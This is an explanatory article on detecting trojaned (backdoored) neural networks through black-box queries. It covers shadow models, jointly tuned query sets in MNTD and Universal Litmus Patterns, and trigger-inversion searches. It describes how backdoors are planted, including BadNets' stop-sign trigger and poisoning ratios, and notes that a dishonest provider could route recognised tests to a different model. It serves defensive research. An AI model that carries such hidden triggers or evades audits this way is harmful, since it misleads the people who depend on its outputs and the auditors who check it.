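# Detecting trojaned models through a black box with jointly optimised queries

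## What is a trojaned model, and why test it by querying?

A trojaned model, often called a backdoored model, is a machine-learning model with hidden behaviour that an attacker can set off. On ordinary inputs it performs about as well as a clean model, which is one for the same task without hidden behaviour. When an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model returns an output that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) compares this with the Trojan programs of ordinary computer security, which pass information to the attacker while the infected computer goes on working normally.

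One way to look for a trojan is to run the model on a short, fixed list of inputs, called the query set, and pass its outputs to a second classifier, called the detector, which scores how likely the model is to be trojaned. In 2019 two research groups proposed optimising the inputs jointly with the detector. Inputs chosen this way are called tuned queries. The method suits people who can query a model but cannot inspect its internals.

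The standard example of a trojan involves a traffic sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a dataset of 8,612 images of American road signs and a classifier that sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and their target label was "speed limit". The trojaned classifier averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained without the trojan, but it labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the classifier labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

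A buyer would normally check such a model by measuring its accuracy on test images that the seller has never had. Those images contain no triggers, so the test doesn't show how the model behaves when one appears. The small loss of accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the trojan either. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, the trojaned classifier averaged 90.2% on clean images, slightly better than the untrojaned one, and a buyer would have no untrojaned version for comparison anyway. Passing the buyer's test is part of the attacker's aim. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a successful trojan as one that leaves accuracy on clean test data about the same and has a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs from all the other classes that receive the target label.

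Trying triggers one by one is impractical, because a patch of 5 × 5 pixels with 256 shades of grey allows 2^200 patterns, and its position in the image can vary too. There may not be a single target label to look for either. Gu and colleagues also built a handwritten-digit classifier in which the trigger caused each digit to be labelled as the next one up, so each class had its own target.

### Judging a model, an input or a training set

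*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), distinguishes three kinds of trojan detection. Model-level detection determines whether a model is trojaned. Input-level detection determines whether a given input will trigger a trojan in an untrusted model, and dataset-level detection searches a training set for examples that an attacker has planted. In the road-sign example, these correspond to vetting the classifier before it goes into the car, screening every camera image on the road, and checking the 8,612 pictures before training begins.

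Inspecting the training set requires having it, and finds nothing if the attacker changed the model's weights directly. Screening inputs has to continue for as long as the model is in use. *SCALE-UP* (2023), an input-level method, lists speed as one of its two main goals because the service cannot return its answer until the check is over. A model-level check happens once, and Xu and colleagues argue that a user who finds no trojan can then deploy the model with no further overhead.

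That argument holds only while the model stays the same. Someone who downloads the model file can be sure that it does, but a customer who uses the model through an API, the interface through which a company's software sends inputs to a model on somebody else's servers, cannot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) starts from the observation that such customers can see little or nothing of what the provider is running. If they test the model and find no trojan, that result applies only to the model that was running at the time.

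Model-level detection nonetheless became the main concern of the largest public effort in the field, the TrojAI programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme chose this focus because organisations take models from vendors and open repositories, or adapt somebody else's, and often have only the finished model, or access to it, and none of the training data.

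### What a black box gives away

Black-box access is the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its weights or internal activations. API customers are the clearest example of people with this kind of access. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied the machine-learning services of Google and Amazon, where customers could upload data, have the service train a model on it and query that model, but could not download it or learn what kind of model it was. The providers charged per query, which is one reason a defender has a query budget, a limit on how many queries one model under test may receive.

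Xu and colleagues also have in mind a marketplace that vets the models its sellers submit. The need for queries is less clear here, because a marketplace that holds the model files could look inside them. Reese and colleagues describe two main families of detection in TrojAI: statistical analysis of the weights, and trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to a pattern that sets off the trojan. They judge inversion to have been arguably the more successful. Weight analysis is impossible without the weights, and Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *ArcGen* that inversion often needs gradients, which a cloud service does not return. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) probes models with only random noise, but it feeds the noise straight into the model's last layers, so it too needs access to the internals. The marketplace has to rely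 on queries when sellers treat those internals as trade secrets and offer only an interface.

Black boxes differ in how much they return. The most permissive kind gives the defender a probability for every class. Xu and colleagues use "black-box" in this sense, as does *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), a later detection method. A stricter kind returns only the top label, such as "speed limit", without the probability of "stop" or any other class. *AEVA* (2021) is a method for model-level detection under that restriction.

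Language models can also be tested through their generated text, and many commercial services provide something between text alone and full probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists services from OpenAI and Google that document log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) for up to 20 candidate tokens, or word fragments, at each step. In the tests of *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), several other closed endpoints rejected requests for log-probabilities or returned none that were usable. The cap of 20 may lose little information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared capped and full distributions on questions with a yes-or-no verdict and found almost identical results, because "yes" and "no" were nearly always among the top 20.

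In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) measured how much the grade matters for a different task, working out how a classifier was built. They sent 100 ordinary images to handwritten-digit classifiers and tried to infer twelve facts about each one from its outputs, such as whether it used dropout (a training technique that switches off random units) and which optimisation algorithm had trained it.

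| What the classifier returns for each image | Average accuracy over the twelve facts |
|---|---|
| A probability for every digit | 73.4% |
| All ten digits, ranked by likelihood | 69.7% |
| The least likely digit only | 54.4% |
| The most likely digit only | 39.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 34.9% |

Most of the useful information is in the outputs that an ordinary user would ignore. Good classifiers almost always agree on the top digit, so it is hard to identify a classifier from that digit alone, and adding just the runner-up helped a lot. These figures are not about trojans, but the same reasoning should apply to trojaned models, because they are built to agree with clean ones on ordinary inputs.

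Better queries can make up for some of the loss. When Oh and colleagues replaced the 100 ordinary images with a single optimised image for each fact, accuracy from the top label alone rose to 52.7%.

### From outputs to a score

To train a detector, the defender needs examples of clean and trojaned models. The defender trains these examples, called shadow models, and so knows which are trojaned. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned shadow models for each task. They assumed the defender had little data, equal to 2% of the original training set, so the shadow models performed poorly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean shadow models reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. Weak shadow models can still be used to train a detector, as long as the outputs of clean and trojaned ones differ in much the same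 way as they do for the models under test.

Every model then receives the same query set, and the defender joins each model's outputs into one list of numbers, the response vector. Suppose the road-sign classifier outputs probabilities for stop, speed limit and warning, in that order. If it returns (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) for one query and (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) for another, its response vector is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03, 0.20, 0.75, 0.05). In general, k queries to a model with c classes give c × k numbers. Xu and colleagues used ten queries, so the response vector of a ten-class model had 100 numbers.

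The detector takes this list and returns a score. It is an ordinary classifier, except that each of its training examples represents an entire model. In MNTD, it is a neural network with only two layers. Suppose the defender rejects any model that scores over 0.5. If the detector gives the vector above a score of 0.8, they reject the road-sign classifier.

Researchers mostly avoid choosing that threshold by reporting the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the trojaned model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Xu and colleagues reported an average of about 0.97 on their tasks,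 which used small models for digits, small photographs, one-second voice commands, electricity records and film reviews.

A detector with a high AUC can still create a lot of wasted work when trojans are rare. If a marketplace has 1,000 submissions, ten of them trojaned, and uses a threshold at which the detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models, the detector will flag about 59 models, about 50 of them clean. The AUC would be the same if half of the submissions were trojaned, because it doesn't depend on how common trojans are.

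### Classifiers of classifiers

Training one classifier to judge others is an older idea than trojan detection, and it began as an attack. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) wanted to learn trade secrets from a competitor's product. They trained many classifiers on datasets with and without some property, then trained a "meta-classifier" to tell the two groups apart. This let them infer, for instance, the accents of the speakers in a speech recogniser's training data. They assumed complete access to the classifier under attack and used its internal parameters as the meta-classifier's input.

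This worked less well on neural networks. *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey, gives two reasons. The networks have an enormous number of parameters, and reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so the same function has a huge number of descriptions. A response vector avoids both problems because it is short and reordering the neurons doesn't change it.

Shokri and colleagues applied the approach to black-box models and coined the term "shadow models". They wanted to test whether a given record, such as a hospital patient's, was in a model's training data. They trained shadow models on data they controlled, and taught an attack model to distinguish a model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on other records. On one dataset of shopping records, the attack model's median accuracy was 94% against models from Google's service and 74% against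 models from Amazon's.

Neither of these attacks optimised its inputs. Oh and colleagues did so in a paper at the ICLR conference in 2018. They built a collection of 11,282 digit classifiers, which took about 40 days of computing on a graphics processor, and trained what they called "a classifier of classifiers" on 5,000 of them. With 100 ordinary digit images as queries, it reached the 73.4% accuracy in the table. When they also optimised the images, alternating between updating the images and updating the classifier that interprets the outputs, accuracy rose to 80.1%. The optimisation needs gradients from the models in the training collection, which the researchers own, but they only need to query the model under test. Xu and colleagues credit this work for the query tuning in MNTD. Yang and colleagues put MNTD in the same family as Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), the other 2019 method,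 which also learns its queries.

Two difficulties that Oh and colleagues ran into matter more when there is an adversary. First, their optimised images did not look like digits, which makes the queries easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that a dishonest provider who recognises a test could have a different model answer it. Second, the method worked less well when the classifiers under test differed from the training collection, for example by having more layers. It then kept between 70% and 92% of its advantage over guessing. Oh and colleagues advise covering every kind of model one expects to meet. They could nearly do this because a digit classifier involves few design choices and nobody was making those choices to mislead them. A defender who trains trojaned shadow models, however, has to guess what an attacker will do.

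## How are the queries and the detector trained together?

After choosing which trojans to prepare for and training the shadow models, the defender has one optimisation problem left to solve. A single training routine adjusts both the pixels of the queries and the weights of the detector.

### The joint objective

Call the queries x₁, …, xₖ, and write f(x₁) for the outputs of model f on x₁. The response vector is

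r(f) = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₖ)]

and its length is k times the number of classes. The order of the entries matters, because the detector has separate weights for each one. With ten classes, entry 23 is always the output for the third class on the third query. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, use tuned queries to predict other facts about models, such as their accuracy, and they list this as a limitation. The technique does not work as it stands on a repository whose models have different classes, or the same classes in a different order.

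Each shadow model fᵢ has a label bᵢ, which is 1 if the model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean. The detector, whose weights are θ, turns r(fᵢ) into a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy measures how bad that score is: it equals −log sᵢ for a trojaned model and −log(1 − sᵢ) for a clean one. A score of 0.8 therefore costs 0.22 if the model is trojaned and 1.61 if it is clean. The joint objective is to find the query set X and the weights θ that make the total cost as small as possible:

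minimise over X and θ: Σᵢ cross-entropy(sᵢ, bᵢ), where sᵢ = detector_θ(r(fᵢ))

X does not appear on the right-hand side by name. It enters through r, since changing a query changes every model's response vector.

Xu and colleagues begin with a simpler version, in which the defender draws the queries at random, computes each response vector once and optimises only θ. With 4,096 shadow models, ten queries and ten classes, this amounts to training a classifier on a table of 4,096 rows and 100 columns. They found that this worked tolerably well, but trojaned models behave like clean ones on most inputs, so a random query may give the detector very little information. Joint training optimises the queries along with θ, so the columns of the table change during training. Xu and colleagues compare this to feature engineering, or choosing which measurements to give a classifier.

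Tuning a query resembles training a digit classifier, except that the image changes while the classifiers' weights stay fixed, and the loss is an average over classifiers instead of images, as Oh and colleagues point out. With a single optimised image, they needed no detector. They tuned the image so that digit classifiers with max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping the largest value in each small block, would label it "1", and classifiers without such layers would label it "0". The label that an unfamiliar classifier gave to this image correctly showed whether the classifier used max-pooling 94.8% of the time.

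### The training loop

In outline, the defender does the following.

1. Train the shadow models, clean and trojaned, and fix their weights.
2. Fill each query with random numbers. Xu and colleagues draw them from a Gaussian distribution.
3. Pass every query through every shadow model and join the outputs into response vectors.
4. Run the detector on each response vector and add up the cross-entropy.
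5. Compute the gradient of that total, which gives the effect of a small change in each detector weight and, by continuing backwards through the shadow models, in each pixel of each query.
6. Move the weights and the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the total, then go back to step 3.

Joint training works because every operation between the pixels and the final loss is differentiable, so backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a neural network, can run from the loss back to the pixels. It also requires inputs that can change by tiny amounts, which is true of pixels but not words.

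The gradient for a single query shows which models shape it. Most detectors first compute a raw score, which can be any number, and then squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For such a detector,

gradient for xⱼ = Σᵢ (sᵢ − bᵢ) × (effect of fᵢ(xⱼ) on the raw score) × (effect of xⱼ on fᵢ(xⱼ))

The factor sᵢ − bᵢ is the detector's error on model i. It is positive for clean models and negative for trojaned ones, so moving the query a step against the gradient tends to lower the scores of clean models and raise those of trojaned models. The error is close to zero for models that the detector already scores correctly, so the models it still gets wrong affect the queries most.

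The images and the classifier can be updated together or alternately. For stability, Oh and colleagues first trained the classifier for 200 passes through their collection with the images fixed, then switched between updating the images and the classifier every 50 passes for another 200. Every change to the images also changes the inputs that the classifier has learned to classify.

The training loop is fast for small models. On handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to train one shadow model and 125 seconds to train the detector, so the shadow models took up nearly all of the 14 hours of preparation. The loop is slower for large models because each step has to run several models forwards and backwards at once. Kahana and colleagues say the computing resources required are comparable to those for training a model of the same kind, and they regard large networks as an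 unsolved problem for the technique.

### Why black-box access is enough

The effect of a pixel on a model's output depends on the model's weights. The defender has the weights of every model in the sum, because they are all shadow models. The model under test is not in the sum, and the queries and the detector are final before the defender receives it.

A shadow model must therefore be differentiable from end to end, whereas the model under test only has to accept the same inputs and return the same kind of output. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) write in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, the paper that introduced ULP, that they need only the input-output relationship of their models. This is true of the models they test, but they too update their queries by backpropagating through the weights of the shadow models.

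With only black-box access, the defender cannot adjust the queries to the model being tested, as someone with its weights could. The defender has to rely on that model responding to the queries much as some of the shadow models did.

### A worked example

The procedure can be followed by hand if an input is a single number x and each model returns a single number. Suppose the clean shadow model is f(x) = 0.2x and the trojaned one is f(x) = 0.2x + max(0, x − 1). The extra term is zero until x passes 1, so the models differ only on inputs above 1, which stand for inputs that contain the trigger. There is one query, and the detector's score is sigmoid(f(x)), so the raw score, before the sigmoid, is the model's output.

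Start the query at x = 1.2. The clean model returns 0.24 and the trojaned model 0.44, a gap of 0.20, and the detector gives them scores of 0.560 and 0.608. Each model contributes its error multiplied by its slope, which at this point is 0.2 for the clean model and 1.2 for the trojaned one:

- clean: (0.560 − 0) × 0.2 = 0.112
- trojaned: (0.608 − 1) × 1.2 = −0.470
- total: −0.358

Because the total is negative, the loss falls as x rises. A step of size 1 moves the query to 1.2 + 0.358, or about 1.56. The clean model now returns 0.31 and the trojaned model 0.87, so one step has widened the gap from 0.20 to about 0.56.

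| Query x | Clean output | Trojaned output | Gap | Total cost | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.39 | +0.01 |
| 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.32 | −0.36 |
| 1.56 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 1.21 | −0.24 |
| 2.62 | 0.52 | 2.14 | 1.62 | 1.10 | about 0 |

If the defender keeps updating the query without changing the detector, the query settles near 2.62, because beyond that point the clean model's rising output adds more to the loss than the trojaned model's rising output removes. The detector still scores the clean model at 0.63 there, on the wrong side of 0.5, although the two outputs are far apart. A real detector needs its own weights because the one in this example has nothing to adjust. Suppose the score is sigmoid(w × (f(x) − t)), where w and t can be trained. The first query step alone separates the outputs to 0.31 and 0.87, and setting t = 0.59 and w = 10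 would then put the threshold between them and give scores of 0.06 and 0.94.

If the query starts at x = 0.5 instead, both models return 0.10 with a slope of 0.2. The detector scores each of them at 0.525, so their contributions to the gradient are 0.525 × 0.2 and −0.475 × 0.2, which nearly cancel, leaving about +0.01. A step against this gradient moves the query down to 0.49, slightly further from the region where the models differ, and more steps take it towards 0. Adjusting the detector would not help either, because any detector gives the same score to two models that return the same number. The total loss then cannot fall below 2 log 2, or about 1.39, which is the loss from scoring both models 0.5.

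### Starting points and several queries

In the example, a query that starts just above x = 1 moves up and finds the trojan, while one that starts just below moves down and never finds it. Gradients depend only on how the models behave very close to the query, so following them can enlarge a difference that already appears there but cannot direct the query towards one that appears only farther away.

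Starting several queries at random values partly solves the problem. A starting value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is above 1 about 16% of the time. With ten independent starts, at least one is above 1 about 82% of the time.

Tuning should be easier with real networks than this. Two networks trained separately seldom give exactly the same output on any input, and random queries would have been useless to Xu and colleagues if clean and trojaned models had differed only on inputs with the trigger. So tuning usually has some small difference to start from. In the experiment with a single tuned image, Oh and colleagues found that starting from a real digit, random noise or plain grey made little difference. That result may not carry over to trojans, because max-pooling affects a classifier's outputs on nearly every image, whereas an attacker tries to confine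 a trojan's effect to inputs with the trigger.

There is another reason to use several queries, which is that different trojans respond to different inputs. Add a second trojaned model to the example, f(x) = 0.2x + max(0, −x − 1), whose hidden behaviour begins below −1. At x = 1.56 it returns 0.31, exactly as the clean model does, so the query that exposes trojan A, the original one, is useless against the new trojan B. A second query at −1.56 solves the problem:

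| Model | Output at x = 1.56 | Output at x = −1.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Trojan A | 0.87 | −0.31 |
| Trojan B | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A detector that adds the two outputs gets 0 for the clean model and 0.56 for each trojaned one, and neither output would have been enough alone. In a real query set, the queries rarely have such distinct roles, because each query's gradient is a sum over thousands of shadow models with different triggers, so the query is a compromise among them.

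### MNTD and ULP side by side

The two methods of 2019 share this objective but differ in almost every choice around it.

| | MNTD | ULP |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned for each task | 800 to 2,000 for each dataset, about half of them trojaned |
| Quality of shadow models | Much weaker than the models under test | About the same as the models under test |
| Queries | 10 | 1, 5 or 10 |
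| What the detector reads | Joined outputs | Joined logits |
| Detector | Two-layer neural network | Softmax classifier |
| Penalty on the queries | None | Penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels |

Xu and colleagues trained everything, from the shadow models to the queries, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam is a common optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each number it adjusts. Xu and colleagues also trained 256 clean and 256 trojaned models for validation.

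Kolouri and colleagues were inspired by universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make a network misclassify most of the images they are added to. They looked for single images that would be informative about most networks. For each dataset, they trained one pool of accurate models and split it into shadow models and models under test, with different triggers in the two groups. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs and the hardest of their four datasets, the code page for *Universal Litmus Patterns* gives instructions to train 2,000 shadow models, half clean and half trojaned with ten of the triggers, and then 200 test models, half clean and half trojaned with ten other triggers. ULP's results therefore describe a defender whose shadow models differ from the models under test only in the details of the attack. MNTD's defender has a harder task in this respect.

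The detector in ULP reads logits, the raw scores a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. Someone who has downloaded a model can read these directly. A customer of an API that returns probabilities can take their logarithms, which differ from the logits only by one unknown constant for each query. A softmax classifier, in the usual sense of the term, computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each possible verdict and turns the sums into probabilities. This is simpler than MNTD's detector, whose extra layer lets it respond to combinations of outputs. Detection in ULP therefore depends more on the queries, which have to produce responses that a weighted sum can separate.

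ULP's objective also has an additional term:

minimise over X and θ: Σᵢ cross-entropy(sᵢ, bᵢ) + λ × Σⱼ R(xⱼ)

R is the total variation of a query, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, so the penalty favours smooth images over speckled ones. Ten colour images of 32 × 32 pixels contain 30,720 adjustable numbers, far more than the 800 shadow models that Kolouri and colleagues used for images of that size. The penalty makes it harder for the queries to overfit to those particular models. Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random units in the shadow models during training to imitate a wider range of architectures.

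Kolouri and colleagues also tried shorter response vectors, keeping only the maximum or the average of each class's logits over the queries. With ten queries and ten classes, either variant reduces 100 numbers to ten. Neither did better than joining all the logits, and some results were worse. They do not explain this, but the two-query example suggests how it can happen. The highest output is 0.31 for both the clean model and trojan B, so a detector given only the maximum could not tell them apart. The average would still separate them in this example, but it discards which query produced which response.

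### What tuned queries look like

Tuned queries do not look like the images the models normally receive. Xu and colleagues show one for handwritten digits. It consists mostly of local patterns so faint that they had to multiply the contrast by five to make them visible. Kahana and colleagues, who tuned queries on small photograph classifiers, describe "low-level, almost adversarial patterns", meaning that the patterns resembled the fine-grained noise researchers use to fool image classifiers.

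Xu and colleagues suspect that such images expose a trojan because they resemble the triggers in the shadow models. About four in five of their trojaned shadow models had a small trigger, no larger than 5 × 5 pixels, so a query full of small local patterns would be a good way to activate them. One comparison fits this idea. They also trained a version of MNTD on clean shadow models only, in which the detector learns what normal responses look like and flags anything else. The tuned query from that version had a more global pattern and looked more like a digit. They attribute this to the absence of triggers, which meant the query only had to fit the behaviour of clean models. However, the two versions also use different objectives, so the absence of triggers may not be the only cause. A more direct test would be to train the shadow models only on triggers that cover the whole image and see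 whether the local patterns disappear.

Kolouri and colleagues' intuition is that an image classifier learns the distinctive features of each class and recognises them almost anywhere in an image, and that a trojaned network has learned the trigger as a key feature of the target label. They believe that tuning turns each query into "a collection of a wide variety of triggers", so a network trained on any one of those triggers is likely to react to that query.

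This account has some gaps. ULP detected models whose triggers had played no part in the tuning. If a query is just a collage of the training triggers, this result makes sense only if the new triggers shared features with the old ones. That is plausible for a set of 20 small patches from one source, but an attacker's own design might not share those features. Also, in these experiments the trigger changed the label only for images of one chosen class, and Kolouri and colleagues describe the trojaned network as having learned to combine the features of that class with those of the trigger. A query containing the trigger alone might therefore not fully set off the hidden behaviour. It could still shift the logits enough for detection, which does not require the model's top label to change.

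Kahana and colleagues suggest that tuned queries may look the way they do partly because of overfitting. Queries are easy to interpret in one of their tasks, because each is just the coordinates of a point. The task uses small networks that each store one picture by taking a point's coordinates and returning the brightness there, and the goal is to tell from a network's outputs what its picture shows. When the researchers tuned the locations directly, as MNTD and ULP tune pixels, many ended up scattered, some of them far outside the picture, where a network's outputs are unpredictable. For pictures of clothing, 128 directly tuned queries identified the type of garment 80.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for 128 random locations.

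To fix this, they stopped tuning each query separately. Each query now has its own short list of numbers, which a small shared network, called a generator, converts into the actual input. The gradients travel one stage further back, through the query and into the generator. The generator has only linear layers, so it cannot produce arbitrary detail, and a change that helps one query tends to help the others. Accuracy on the clothing task rose to 87.7%. In the version with handwritten digits, the new queries clustered on the digit itself, and a person could read it from the network's answers even though the queries covered less than 20% of the picture. For photograph classifiers, the generator's queries had visibly more structure but still depicted nothing recognisable.

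Kahana and colleagues also examined how classifiers answered these strange images. They ranked classifiers by predicted accuracy and scored the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. Accurate classifiers tended to answer the tuned queries confidently, while poor ones spread their probabilities more evenly over the classes. A predictor given only the evenness of each answer reached 0.877, compared with about 0.93 for one given every probability. A query can evidently be informative without resembling anything, as long as the models being compared differ in how confidently they answer it. It is less clear how much of this applies to trojans, which were not among their tasks, because most of a model's answers may show no sign of a trojan, whereas nearly all of them reveal something about its accuracy. Both teams of 2019 also found, unlike Kahana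 and colleagues, that directly tuned queries beat random ones.

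## What do tuned queries gain over random ones, or over searching each model separately?

To measure what tuning adds, Kolouri and colleagues trained their detector again with noise images instead of tuned ones, keeping everything else the same. Each colour channel of each pixel was a random whole number from 0 to 255. The table shows the AUC with ten noise images and with ten tuned ones. The road signs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes. VGG and ResNet are common image classifier designs.

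| Models under test | Ten noise images | Ten tuned images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), VGG-like | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Road signs (GTSRB), VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Road signs (GTSRB), ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-like | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Random noise queries were little better than guessing on everything except digits. Xu and colleagues made the same comparison for MNTD and found that the AUC fell by up to 30 points without tuning, depending on the task.

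Tuning also depends on having examples of trojaned models. Xu and colleagues tested two main types of trigger: patches, which overwrite a small part of the input, and blended triggers, which mix a faint pattern into all of it. When they tuned the queries on clean shadow models only, the AUC for patches on digits was 0.62, compared with 0.998 for the full method. For blended triggers on digits, the clean-only version did no better than guessing. On electricity records, however, it matched or nearly matched the full method, and Xu and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

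Random noise is a weak baseline, though, and neither team tried ordinary images from the task, which might have done better. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from a different kind of detector, which judges models by how far their outputs are from those of known clean models. It misjudged 3 of 28 CIFAR-10 classifiers with random images and 2 with ordinary test images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the figures were 7 and 2. These tests used the whole test set, which for CIFAR-10 is 10,000 images, so ten ordinary photographs might do much worse. Still, some of the gap in the table may exist because noise makes poor queries.

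### Why noise works at all on easy tasks

Kolouri and colleagues were surprised that noise could reveal trojans in digit classifiers. The reason may be that they had poisoned these classifiers heavily, with a 50% ratio of triggered to clean images in training. When they lowered this ratio in stages to 1%, using five queries each time, detection with tuned queries stayed above 95%, while detection with noise fell to almost 60%. Noise seems to pick up side effects of heavy poisoning, and a lightly poisoned model has fewer of them.

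The digits themselves probably help too. A handwritten digit is a few bright strokes in the middle of a dark image, so a clean classifier learns very little about bright pixels in the corners. Kolouri and colleagues put their triggers there, using 5 × 5 patterns of black and white pixels. A noise image has bright and dark pixels in all four corners, some of which will match part of any such trigger. In photographs the corners can contain almost anything, so a trojaned classifier has to learn a more exact response to its trigger to stay accurate on clean images.

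Berta and colleagues gave trojaned classifiers photographs that belonged to none of the classes and were unrelated to the trojan. In many cases, the classifiers assigned a large share of them to the target label, as if it had become a category for anything unlike the training images. Noise is also unlike the images any classifier is trained on, so it might push trojaned models towards their target labels in the same way. But the trojans in this study used whole categories of natural photographs as triggers, and a model trained with a single small patch as its trigger is less likely to generalise so broadly.

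### Searching a model for its trigger

The main alternative to a fixed query set is trigger inversion, which runs a new search on each model. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse (2019), which both teams used as a baseline.

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by a pattern p and a mask m, which says how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

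For each label, the defender uses gradients to find a pattern and mask that make the model give that label to a set of clean images, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. Such a trigger exists for every label, even in a clean model, because covering enough of an image will change any classifier's answer. In a trojaned model, the attacker has built in a shortcut to the target label, so that label needs a smaller mask. Suppose nine of a model's ten labels each require changing about 80 pixels, and the tenth requires only 12. The tenth label is then suspicious, and the pattern and mask found for it approximate the attacker's trigger.

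Searching each model separately requires the model's weights and some clean images. The target label must also stand out from the others. Xu and colleagues point out that this comparison between labels needs at least three classes and fails when the trigger shifts every class to a different one, because no single label is then unusual.

Black-box versions replace the gradients with many queries. Two examples are B3D, which Dong and colleagues proposed in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, and AEVA. Neither needs shadow models. According to *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), both construct a trigger for each class and then look for one that is abnormally small, so they have the same problem with trojans that have many target labels.

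DeBackdoor itself is for a developer who has one model, a few clean images and no way to see inside. It asks directly whether any trigger works. The natural measure is the attack success rate, but this is hard to improve in small steps. If a candidate trigger changes a stop sign's probabilities from 0.80 for "stop" and 0.10 for "speed limit" to 0.60 and 0.30, the search is going in the right direction, yet the top label is still "stop" and the success rate hasn't moved. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version. For each image they take the margin δ, which is the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label, and average

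1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

over the images, where λ controls the smoothing. In the example, δ rises from −0.70 to −0.30, so the smoothed score rises as well. The method needs class probabilities for this, and a top label alone would not be enough.

The search uses simulated annealing, starting with a random trigger and repeatedly making a small random change, such as altering a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps any change that raises the score. It also keeps some that lower it, often at first and rarely towards the end, which helps it leave a mediocre solution that no single change would improve. If the best trigger for some label succeeds on nearly every image, the developer treats the model as trojaned.

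Popovic and colleagues found that 32 images and 10,000 steps were enough. Scoring each new candidate takes 32 queries, so the search uses about 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for a ten-class model. That covers one family of triggers, such as patches. Every other family needs its own search, though two of the more complex ones needed only 1,000 steps. If the trigger might work on only one class of input, the developer has to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches instead of ten for a ten-class model. MNTD sends ten queries in total, which would cost one cent if an API charged a dollar per thousand queries, compared with $3,200 for the basic ten-label search.

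### Which approach detects more trojans?

Xu and colleagues compared MNTD with Neural Cleanse and three other methods. Activation Clustering looks for two separate groups among the model's internal responses to its training data, and Spectral Signature looks for outliers in that data. STRIP mixes an input with clean ones and checks whether the model stays confident, as it would if a trigger determined the answer.

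| Task and trigger | Activation Clustering | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signature | STRIP | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Digits, blended | 0.79 | 0.90 | ≤ 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Voice commands, patch | 0.80 | 0.91 | ≤ 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
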